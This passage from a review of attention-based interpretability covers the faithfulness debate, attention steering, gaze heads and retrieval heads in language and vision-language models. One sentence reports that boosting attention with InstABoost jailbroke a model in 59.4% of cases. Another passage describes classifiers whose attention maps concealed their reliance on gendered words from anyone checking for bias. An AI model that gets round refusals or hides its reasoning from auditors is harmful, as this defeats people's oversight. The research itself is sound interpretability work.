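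The test shows which words are useful for the task, but not which words the recurrent model used, because the simple network is a different model with different states. On IMDB, for example, the adversary predicted as well as the original while attending to words that were poor evidence on their own.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. For Jain and Wallace, attention explains a prediction only if very different attention would have changed the prediction. On this view, if attention on "waste" and attention on "was" lead to the same prediction, neither heatmap shows which word was responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider this too strict and describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". A prediction may have several valid explanations, just as either copy of the library notice can account for the answer "1921".

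An explanation is **plausible** if people find it convincing and **faithful** if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) illustrates the difference with a system that predicts rain on the premise that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation based on air pressure and clouds would be more plausible, but only the one about the god would be faithful, and the system's designers would need the faithful explanation to find the fault.

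*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues with classifiers that relied on gendered words such as pronouns. Training penalised attention to those words, so they disappeared from the attention heatmaps, but the classifiers kept using them. Someone checking the heatmaps for bias would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers were unbiased.

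In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because people can only say whether an explanation seems reasonable. They add that tests of faithfulness shouldn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct, since wrong predictions need faithful explanations too. By these criteria, much of the evidence about attention and correctness can't serve as a test of faithfulness.

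Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs should have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so an explanation method fails if it gives them different explanations. A method can fail either test because of a single counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation always simplifies the model's reasoning. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

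Attention mass is faithful, in the narrow sense relevant here, if the amount of attention on a piece of text predicts the effect of removing it. Finding another set of weights that gives the same output doesn't settle whether it does. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out correlations bear directly on this question, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute them. Bibal and colleagues cite later work by Neely and colleagues that found only slight agreement among many explanation methods. That finding weakens the case for judging attention by gradients, but it is less of an objection to the leave-one-out results because those measure the effect of removal itself.

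### An information-theoretic defence

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) defended attention with a different measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They tested whether the states with the most attention also have the most mutual information with the model's output.

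For each test text, they ranked the states by attention weight. They then pooled the top-ranked states across texts, the second-ranked states and so on, clustered them, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and output at each rank. They compared the order by attention with the order by information using a version of Kendall's τ that counts the high ranks more heavily.

The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, which scores each state with a small neural network and was used in most of the 2019 experiments. It was 0.74 for a deeper version of that network and 0.45 for dot-product attention. Recurrent models with additive attention averaged 0.92. When Wen and colleagues froze the states and trained a new attention layer on them, τ stayed the same or rose slightly, so the layer can learn to find informative states by itself. The order was unreliable where weights were nearly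 equal.

These correlations are much higher than Jain and Wallace's, but they measure something different. Pooling by rank shows the average pattern across a dataset, so a heatmap for one text could still be misleading. A state can also be informative about the output but have little influence on it if other states carry the same information. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis links the output to the states, not to the input words.

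They also repeated the test on adversaries of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained, and τ fell by no more than 0.09, which they take as a sign that attention is robust. On AG News, however, the adversary's weights had a JSD of 0.66 from the original weights, so the two models attended to almost entirely different words, yet both scored well. A reader therefore can't use a high score to decide which of two conflicting heatmaps to believe.

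In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention provides a partial but valuable signal that needs causal tests. Heatmaps can suggest which parts of a model to examine, but only an intervention can show which of them drive its behaviour. Interventions can, however, put a model into states it would never reach in normal use, an objection that also applies to Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights.

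### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that permuting attention weights substantially reduced performance in transformer-style models, whereas it had made little difference in recurrent models that classify a single text. A recurrent network has already moved information between words before its attention layer runs, while a transformer relies on attention to do this in every layer, so shuffling the weights disrupts everything computed afterwards. This shows that transformers depend on their attention patterns, but it doesn't show that the attention mass on a passage predicts the passage's influence.

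The problem of mixed states carries over to transformers, and *LLMs Explain't* (2026) raises it for their later layers. The recurrent classifiers mixed information across tokens only once before their attention layer, while a late attention head in a language model follows dozens of rounds of mixing.

In one respect, the classifiers were a more favorable test of attention than a transformer would be. Their weighted sum went straight to the output layer, with no other heads to compensate for a change and no later blocks to transform the result. If the weights were only a noisy guide to influence in that setting, a researcher has little reason to trust a single head among hundreds without testing it. However, a large model may contain a few heads whose attention predicts influence well, and experiments on one attention layer could not show whether such heads exist. Bibal and colleagues noted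 in 2022 that few contributions to the debate had examined models with several heads.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the early studies mostly concerned classification and extends the question to models that generate text. A classifier makes one decision per text, so a word has one influence to measure, whereas a passage can be essential for one word of a generated answer and irrelevant to the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls still apply to generated text. A researcher can replace a head's pattern with uniform attention to check whether the pattern matters, and can compare an altered pattern with the variation between training runs before calling it unusual.

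## Experiments that altered attention in language and vision-language models

Researchers have also changed the attention weights of large transformers while keeping the input the same, as in the classifier experiments on much smaller models. The results range from no measurable effect to near-complete control over what a model describes. Several experiments use vision-language models, which convert an image into a series of tokens that attention heads process in the same way as words.

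### Adding a bias before the softmax

The usual method is to add a number δ to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. This multiplies their exponentiated scores by e^δ. If the chosen tokens had an attention mass of m in some head, their new mass is

m′ = m e^δ / (m e^δ + 1 − m)

With δ = 2, the factor is 7.39, so a mass of 0.10 becomes 0.45, while a mass of 0.001 becomes only 0.007. The same bias can therefore change attention far more in one head than in another.

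Even a large shift in attention helps an answer only if the chosen tokens' value vectors support that answer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also notes this limit.

### More attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tested whether function words help a model retain context. They counted articles, prepositions and punctuation as function words. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention to a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than to one five positions back. If function words relay information across such distances, giving them more attention might compensate for this decline.

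The experiment used

A′(t, j) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B(j))

where B(j) is δ if token j is a function word and 0 otherwise. Every head in every layer received the same bias, with values of δ up to 2.

At δ = 2, average attention to function words five positions back rose 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These increases are small for such a large bias. In a single head, the formula gives so small an increase only if function words already receive about 80% of the attention. The averages don't show which heads changed. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at this distance and acknowledge that the bias might have moved less attention at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

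| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40–90 |

The harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B is doubtful. The largest loss rests on two seeds and occurred at δ = 0.1, which can directly raise a token's weight by at most about 11%. It is also unclear what the percentage points measure, because the paper calls the outcome "degradation", a term it formally defines as the loss of attention with distance but also uses for worse predictions.

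Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that the attention they receive is mostly a by-product. They support this with an experiment that inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. A new comma adds a position with its own state, whereas a bias only changes how much attention existing positions receive. However, the content words were inserted at random places, so placement may explain some of the difference. Dangal and Shakya also caution against using attention to decide which stored tokens to discard during generation.

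The other test measured retrieval. Each prompt contained four facts with invented names, separated by filler text, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. As the distance to the fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 36% to 84% for OPT-1.3B. Average attention fell steeply over the same range, and faster in LLaMA, so one would have expected accuracy to fall.

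This is evidence against using average attention to predict retrieval within a model, but a longer distance also meant more filler between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Dangal and Shakya put more emphasis on the comparison between models and describe it as the opposite of what one would predict from attention. That seems wrong, because attention fades more slowly in OPT, which was also the more accurate model.

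### Large effects from lightly attended inputs

Other researchers have left attention unchanged and compared it with a causal measure, one input at a time. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers on elliptic curves, which are given by equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The models used 128 numbers describing a curve to predict whether its rank is 0 or 1, which determines whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. They were about 99% accurate.

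Konda then ran the model on a curve of rank 1 and replaced the model's internal state at one position with the state from a run on a curve of rank 0. The patching effect is the share of the output difference between the two curves that this replacement recovers, averaged over 200 pairs of curves.

| Input position | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
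| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but receives almost no attention, while position 11 receives the most attention and has a negligible effect. The attention figures cover only one of four heads in the first layer, so another head may attend to position 31. The effect of a patch also depends on how much the two curves differ at that position, which attention to a single curve doesn't measure.

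In this case, attention identified the right group of inputs but was a poor guide to which individual inputs mattered. The numbers at prime positions mathematically determine all the others, and across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, found a similar mismatch in a model that attends over its own earlier layers. Each block receives a softmax-weighted average of states from different depths, instead of the usual sum of all earlier outputs. Javadov removed one source at a time by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell on 200 retrieval questions.

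| Source | Mass in feed-forward blocks | Effect of removal | Mass in attention blocks | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial token vectors | 0.228 | 6.38 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Latest completed group of layers | 0.085 | 0.06 | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Older groups of layers | 0.083 | −0.19 | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 | 0.338 | 2.44 |

In the feed-forward blocks, the initial token vectors have less than half the mass of the current state but about five times its effect. Averaging probably explains part of this gap, because the masses are averaged over the whole model, while nearly all of the initial vectors' effect comes from the earliest third of the layers, where their mass may be higher. The study used one small model of this design, which answered 54% of the questions correctly. Because the model's weights are assigned to layers, the result is a warning about softmax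 weights in general and doesn't measure how well attention to a passage predicts the passage's effect.

Attention to whole passages can be just as misleading. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of text into a model's context and measured how much attention each received in a late layer, averaged over heads. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect ranked third in attention. Attention seemed to follow how surprising the wording was. The comparison included only 36 matched cases.

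### Redirecting the heads that follow an image

The clearest success comes from Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. For every head, they measured the attention mass from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question. The average over the six questions is the head's gaze score:

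gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ mass(panel k when the question is about panel k)

A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the first panel scores 0.1, because only one question is about that panel. A head that puts 0.6 on whichever panel the question is about scores 0.6. The score is therefore higher for heads whose attention moves with the question.

The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, are mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model describes a strip freely, their attention moves from panel to panel along with the description. To test whether these heads also control the description, Gandikota and Bau added a very large positive bias to their attention to one panel and a very large negative bias to their attention to the others. They did not change attention to text. They then asked the model about the main event in the strip, and another AI model judged which panel the answer matched.

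On 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The same change to 100 random heads from similar layers gave a match rate of 14.6%, and applying it to all heads gave 0.9%, because the model produced nonsense. However, the control result depends on which random heads are used. Random heads drawn from the half with the lowest gaze scores gave a match rate of 38.6%.

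Gandikota and Bau also switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The order in which the model described the panels correlated with the schedule (Spearman's ρ = 0.87). It still numbered its descriptions "1, 2, 3" whichever panel they covered, so these heads seem to determine the visual content but not the structure of the text.

Earlier methods had ranked heads by their total attention to the image or by how concentrated that attention was. With the same intervention, those rankings did worse, especially for small numbers of heads. The figures are percentages of answers that matched the target panel:

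| Heads redirected | Gaze score | Total image attention | Concentrated image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 |

All three rankings use attention alone. The gaze score is better because it compares attention across questions, so it leaves out heads that attend to the image in the same way whatever the question. It has the same advantage over a ranking by attention mass in a single prompt.

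Gandikota and Bau also tested the heads on photographs. When they directed the heads to the area around one object and asked what was there, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they directed other heads. The model named small objects less often (61.7%) than large ones (80.3%).

The method does not transfer to every model. Four sizes of Qwen3-VL and three other models reached 63% to 83% on the comic strips, but LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 39%, LLaVA-NeXT-7B 35% and Bunny-3B 8%. Training left the image-processing part of these last three models unchanged. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this may be why no comparable heads developed, but they have not tested this with a controlled comparison.

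### Heads found by patching and heads found by attention

A later study, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), examined whether attention had picked out the best heads. It used the same model with simpler images, in which every panel contains a shape and a letter. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

They ranked all 1,152 heads by activation patching. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced one head's query at a time with its query from a run where the answer was in a different panel, and measured how much this raised the logit of the letter in that panel. They kept the top 32 heads and compared them with heads ranked by gaze score, using 500 pairs of runs not used in the selection.

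The comparison used two patches. Replacing the queries should make the model read a different panel of its own image. Replacing the image's value vectors should make it read the correct panel but output the letter from the other run's image. The table shows how often each patch had the expected effect.

| Heads patched | Queries replaced | Image values replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
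| Top 32 by attention on the same task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Top 100 by attention on the same task | 65.3% | 93.4% |
| Top 100 by attention on comic strips | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The query test favours the heads chosen by patching, since the researchers had ranked them by the effect of the same kind of patch. The value test is a fairer comparison, and the 32 heads chosen by patching did much better on it than the top 32 ranked by attention. It took the top 100 heads ranked by attention on the same task to match them. Attention was still good for making a shortlist, since 23 of the 32 heads chosen by patching were among the top 100 ranked by attention on the comic strips, compared with about three expected by chance.

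Attention to the described panel was much less useful for finding heads with other functions. The model first identifies the panel that contains the star, using heads at the word "star". Only three of the 18 heads involved in this step were in the top 100 from the comic strips. Another 16 heads determine the language of the answer, and none of those were in the top 100. A model can depend heavily on heads like these even though they give little attention to the region it describes.

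Gandikota and colleagues also blocked the 32 heads from attending to the image. The model still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the word "star" and the end of the prompt had also obtained information about the letter from the image. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of the answers were still right. When only the 32 heads and the token for the shape could attend to the image, 95.1% were right. The heads are thus enough to identify the letter, but the model can usually identify it without them. The result of blocking these heads alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

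### Restoring attention to an image after retrieval

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *When RAG Hurts* that adding relevant retrieved text to an image prompt reduced attention to the image by 12% to 41% in the last layer. Some reduction is unavoidable because attention weights sum to 1, so the drop alone doesn't indicate a problem. But the models also failed some questions that they had answered correctly without the text. In examples of these failures, attention within the image had moved from the relevant object to the background.

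Their remedy has two parts. The prompt repeats the question, once after the image and once after the retrieved text. Then, in every layer, the method mixes the attention weights of the two copies:

new weights = α × (first copy's weights on the image) + (1 − α) × (second copy's weights)

With α = 0.5, half of the second copy's attention pattern comes from the first copy of the question, which precedes the retrieved text and so could not attend to it.

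The method raised accuracy in all of their main tests, by up to 9.2 percentage points. Repeating the question could help without any change to the weights, so the most informative results are those that separate the two parts. These are accuracies on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.46% | 63.80% |
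| Image, text, question | 68.17% | 61.92% |
| Image, question, text, question | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| Same, with mixed attention | 70.22% | 64.91% |

In LLaVA, repeating the question accounts for 4.19 of the 4.76 points gained, and mixing the attention adds the other 0.57. In Qwen, repetition makes almost no difference and mixing adds 1.06. The change in attention therefore seems to help a little in both models, but the larger gains from the full method are not good evidence that attention has an effect.

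Moving attention in the opposite direction, from the image to the retrieved text, can also help. ALFAR, an earlier method that does this, was tested by Zhao and colleagues for comparison. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on another dataset, InfoSeek, from 45.7% to 48.1%, while their own method reached 48.4%. ALFAR also adjusts the scores of possible next tokens, so its gain may not come from attention. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that too little attention to the image was the main cause of the errors.

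### Boosting attention to instructions

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by 0.01 and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is the same as adding log 100, or about 4.6, to the scores of the highlighted tokens. For example, it would raise the attention mass of a highlighted instruction from 0.05 to 0.84.

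To choose heads, PASTA changes one at a time on up to 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranks the heads by the model's resulting performance, and keeps those near the top for every task. According to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which presents a faster alternative, this search takes about two hours.

The table shows results for LLaMA-7B in per cent. In the middle column, the search for heads did not use the task being tested.

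| Outcome | No steering | Heads from other tasks | Heads from all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the requested JSON format | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Right occupation in that format | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| "He" and "she" changed to "they" on request | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Right occupation named from a biography | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred to an outdated one | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

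For the last two outcomes, the highlighted text was the evidence, either the biography sentence that states the occupation or the new fact. More attention to this evidence made the answers more accurate. For the first two outcomes, the highlighted text was the instruction to use JSON, a standard data format. With heads chosen using other tasks, the model followed this instruction more often but gave the right occupation less often. In GPT-J, even heads chosen with the help of the JSON task raised the share of answers in the right format from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%.

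Later methods avoid the search for heads. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which adjusts attention as the model runs. When the attention mass ψ on the instruction falls below a target, SpotLight adds log(target/ψ) to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head. If ψ is 0.1 and the target is 0.3, the mass rises to 0.25.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use a simpler method called InstABoost. It adds the same constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens in all heads and layers, which is the same kind of bias that Dangal and Shakya gave to function words. They compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these success rates:

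| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Answering questions | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |

Of these three tasks, boosting helped most with emotions, and no method improved the answers to questions. InstABoost's largest gain was on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. It succeeded in 59.4% of cases, compared with 2.5% for SpotLight and none for PASTA or the instruction alone. Too much boosting made models neglect the rest of the prompt. For example, when a model was instructed to sound sad and asked how to define art, it gave a sad answer about art with a SpotLight target of 0.2, but with a target of 0.4 it wrote about its sadness and never answered the question.

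### Why some changes worked

The successful experiments and the function-word experiment differed in which heads they changed, but this can't fully explain their different results. Changing all heads ruined the output in the comic-strip test, and steering all heads with PASTA gave worse results on the JSON task than no steering, but InstABoost works even though it changes all heads.

The size of the change probably matters. PASTA multiplies the relative weight of the highlighted text by 100, and the comic-strip experiment in effect used an infinite factor. InstABoost applies a factor of at most 20, tuned on separate examples, to all heads. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that a moderate bias makes choosing heads unnecessary, because heads that barely attend to the instruction hardly change. With a factor of 5, an attention mass of 0.2 becomes 0.56, but a mass of 0.001 stays below 0.01. Dangal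 and Shakya also changed all heads, and their largest factor, 7.39, is within InstABoost's range, so neither the size of their bias nor its use on all heads explains why it had so little effect.

The type of text is a more likely reason. An instruction, a comic panel or a new fact contains specific information that changes the right output, but a preposition or comma usually doesn't. Function words are also so common that a bias towards them spreads attention over the whole text. When they are the chosen tokens in the deletion formula, the difference p(S) − p(R) between them and the rest is probably close to zero, so the amount of attention they get matters little. Nobody has tested this directly by giving function words and content words the same bias in the same model.

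The studies also measured success differently. In the comic-strip and instruction experiments, an output succeeded if it followed the highlighted material, which is close to a measure of that material's influence. Dangal and Shakya looked for a general improvement in how models use earlier text, which is a harder test because giving some tokens more attention leaves less for others that may be just as useful. The two kinds of outcome can diverge widely within one experiment, as in PASTA's results for GPT-J, where the change was a success judged by format alone but a failure judged by occupation alone.

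Even the successful experiments provide limited support for attention mass as a measure of influence, because they often push attention far outside its normal range. Gandikota and Bau repeated their test with weaker biases. Adding 1 to the scores of the target panel and subtracting 1 from the others multiplies the target's weight relative to them by 7.4, but only 33.2% of the answers then matched the target, compared with 79.8% at a bias of 10. A twofold difference in attention between panels in ordinary use is much smaller than any of these changes, and it may have little effect on the answer even in the heads that control the description best.

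## Choosing heads by where they attend and testing them by removal

A name such as "retrieval head" describes what a head does, but researchers usually assign it from attention weights alone, as they did with the gaze heads. They test the name by removing those heads and checking whether the model loses the ability it describes.

### Retrieval and induction scores

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They gave each head a retrieval score:

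1. Plant a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers.
2. Let the model write its answer token by token.
3. At each step, find the input token to which the head gives the most attention.
4. Count a copy if that token lies in the planted sentence and is identical to the token the model is generating.
5. Divide the number of tokens the head copied by the number of tokens in the planted sentence.
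6. Average the result over many tests.

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, using three planted sentences, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads met this standard, and 45% to 73% scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same definition.

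The retrieval score depends only on which token a head attends to most, so it doesn't measure attention mass. Suppose the model is about to write "2018". A head counts as copying if it gives "2018" a weight of 0.3 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens, but not if it gives "2018" a weight of 0.45 and the start marker 0.55.

The induction score is an older way to label heads by where they attend. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to write B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured the attention part of this behavior with a prefix-matching score, the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence. This score is an attention mass on a one-token passage. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for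 Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) computed it on random token sequences. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

Strictly, an induction head must also copy the token it attends to. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this but, like many studies, uses only the attention criterion. Some evidence supports this shortcut. In the 2022 study, heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially if their prefix-matching scores were among the highest. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that the heads in OPT-66B that mattered little for its tasks also had low prefix-matching scores, so heads with high scores were rarely unimportant.

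The induction score misses heads that match tokens by something other than identity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches words by sound and then copies as an ordinary induction head does, but its matches don't count toward the score because the words differ.

A label can also describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues found an early head with three apparently unrelated behaviours. It attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, from one line break to the previous one, and from "776" to "1" when the year 1776 is split into those two tokens. Unexpectedly, the last behaviour is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. A researcher who tested the head on only one of these tasks would give it a name that leaves out the other two behaviours.

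### How far the labels agree

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared two ways of finding retrieval heads. The first measures how often a head's most attended token, at the position where the answer begins, lies in the planted fact. The second measures the head's attention from the answer's tokens to the fact. In OLMo-2-7B, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54.

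In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of heads scored exactly zero, which makes a rank correlation uninformative, so Bayram compared the lists of top heads instead. Only 22% of the heads on either list were on both, compared with 47% for OLMo-2. Each Qwen list had 59 heads, so they shared about 21. Two random lists of that length from Qwen's 784 heads would share four or five, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the heads on each list are missing from the other.

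The method used to choose heads can change the result of a later experiment. Bayram zeroed the low-frequency components of position encoding in half of each model's retrieval heads to test whether the heads need them to find distant facts. In Mistral-7B, with heads from the first method, this lowered recall by only 0.205 more than zeroing high-frequency components did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same change to other heads in the same layers also reduced recall, so the effect didn't look specific to retrieval. With heads from the second method, recall collapsed completely, and the same change to other heads had no effect.

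Retrieval scores also depend on the task. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned two models on several tasks with long texts and compared the scores of all heads between tasks. The cosine similarity was 0.84 to 0.87 between questions that need one fact and questions that need several. It was only 0.07 or 0.08 between heads that find the number of a document to cite and heads that find the supporting text inside the document. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for chat or longer texts changed the scores little, with a correlation above 0.8 between scores before and after.

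Even within one answer, the heads that meet the definition change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule at every step instead of averaging over tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads qualified at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads qualified at least once. Across five models, between 28% and 51% of the heads that qualified at either of two consecutive steps qualified at both.

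The overlap with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads was only 18% to 46%, partly because the list is long. Even if all 13 active heads in Llama were among the fixed 20, the overlap would be 65%. The actual overlap was 35%, so the fixed list leaves out many active heads. Wu and colleagues had also noticed variation, but they found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in a long-context version of Yi-6B copied at least one token in every test.

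### Removing retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score and tested the models on planted facts they had not used for scoring. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. One planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. A model with only some of its retrieval heads masked still mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it made up a different recommendation.

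The effect of masking retrieval heads depended on whether the model needed to refer back to the text. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered exam questions directly, masking these heads barely changed its performance, probably because it relied on memory. When it wrote out its reasoning first, and so had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, masking the same heads lowered performance considerably.

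Bayram used a passphrase of five random characters so that models could not answer from their training data. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 retrieval heads reduced recall only to 0.58, so the remaining heads were enough for the model to answer more than half of the questions.

The heads active at a particular step seem to matter more than those on a fixed list. Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the active heads, then masked those heads and ran the step again. This did far more damage than masking the same number of heads, on average, chosen from the fixed list or at random. But the comparison favours the heads active at each step, because the researchers already knew which token the model was about to write and masked exactly the heads that pointed to it.

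A head can also meet the definition of a retrieval head without retrieving information well. Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial look-up exercises and another on real questions about long documents. On the real questions, the copy trained on artificial exercises had an F1 of 0.48, and the other had 0.82. They then took the 71 heads that qualified as retrieval heads in both copies and replaced their outputs in the weaker copy with those from the stronger one. This raised the weaker copy's F1 to 0.73, while replacing the outputs of 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. With a different set of artificial training data, however, replacing random heads' outputs helped more than replacing those of the shared retrieval heads (0.70 against 0.51).

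### Scoring what a head writes

Most of these removal tests used literal copying, where the token a head should attend to is also the token the model should write. This favours attention-based scores. Suppose instead that in a long text, Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in France. A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". Its retrieval score would be zero because the two tokens differ.

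Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by how much they raise the correct answer's logit when reading from the relevant passage. For every input token j, they compute its direct contribution c(j), which is the attention weight times the projection on the answer. For a passage S with n tokens in a text of N tokens, a head's score is

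score = Σⱼ c(j), for j in S, − n / (N − n) × Σⱼ c(j), for j outside S

The second term is the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. Subtracting it removes the effect of heads that raise the answer's logit regardless of where they attend. For example, if a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average 12-token stretch of the remaining text contributes 0.23, so the score is 4.47. The final score is an average over answer tokens in trials where the model answered mostly correctly.

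If every token had the same projection on the answer, the score would be proportional to the head's attention mass on the passage minus its mass on an average stretch of equal length. Gema and colleagues use two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" to illustrate how far attention and contribution can differ. One gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while the other gives it 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

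The method was tested on NoLiMa, a set of questions about long texts that a model can't answer by matching words. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its query with its average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the text. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the top five heads by logit contribution lowered the score to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to 0.000.

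Disabling the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores on a copying test still left the model with a score of 0.292 on NoLiMa. Choosing which heads to disable by their retrieval scores on NoLiMa itself worked less well, leaving a score of 0.337. The top head's retrieval score was 0.97 on the copying test but 0.03 on NoLiMa, where the attended token rarely matches the generated one.

Much of this advantage comes from dropping the requirement that the tokens match rather than from measuring what the heads write. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by the difference in attention mass alone, using the same formula without the projections. The table shows the NoLiMa score after they disabled the top heads.

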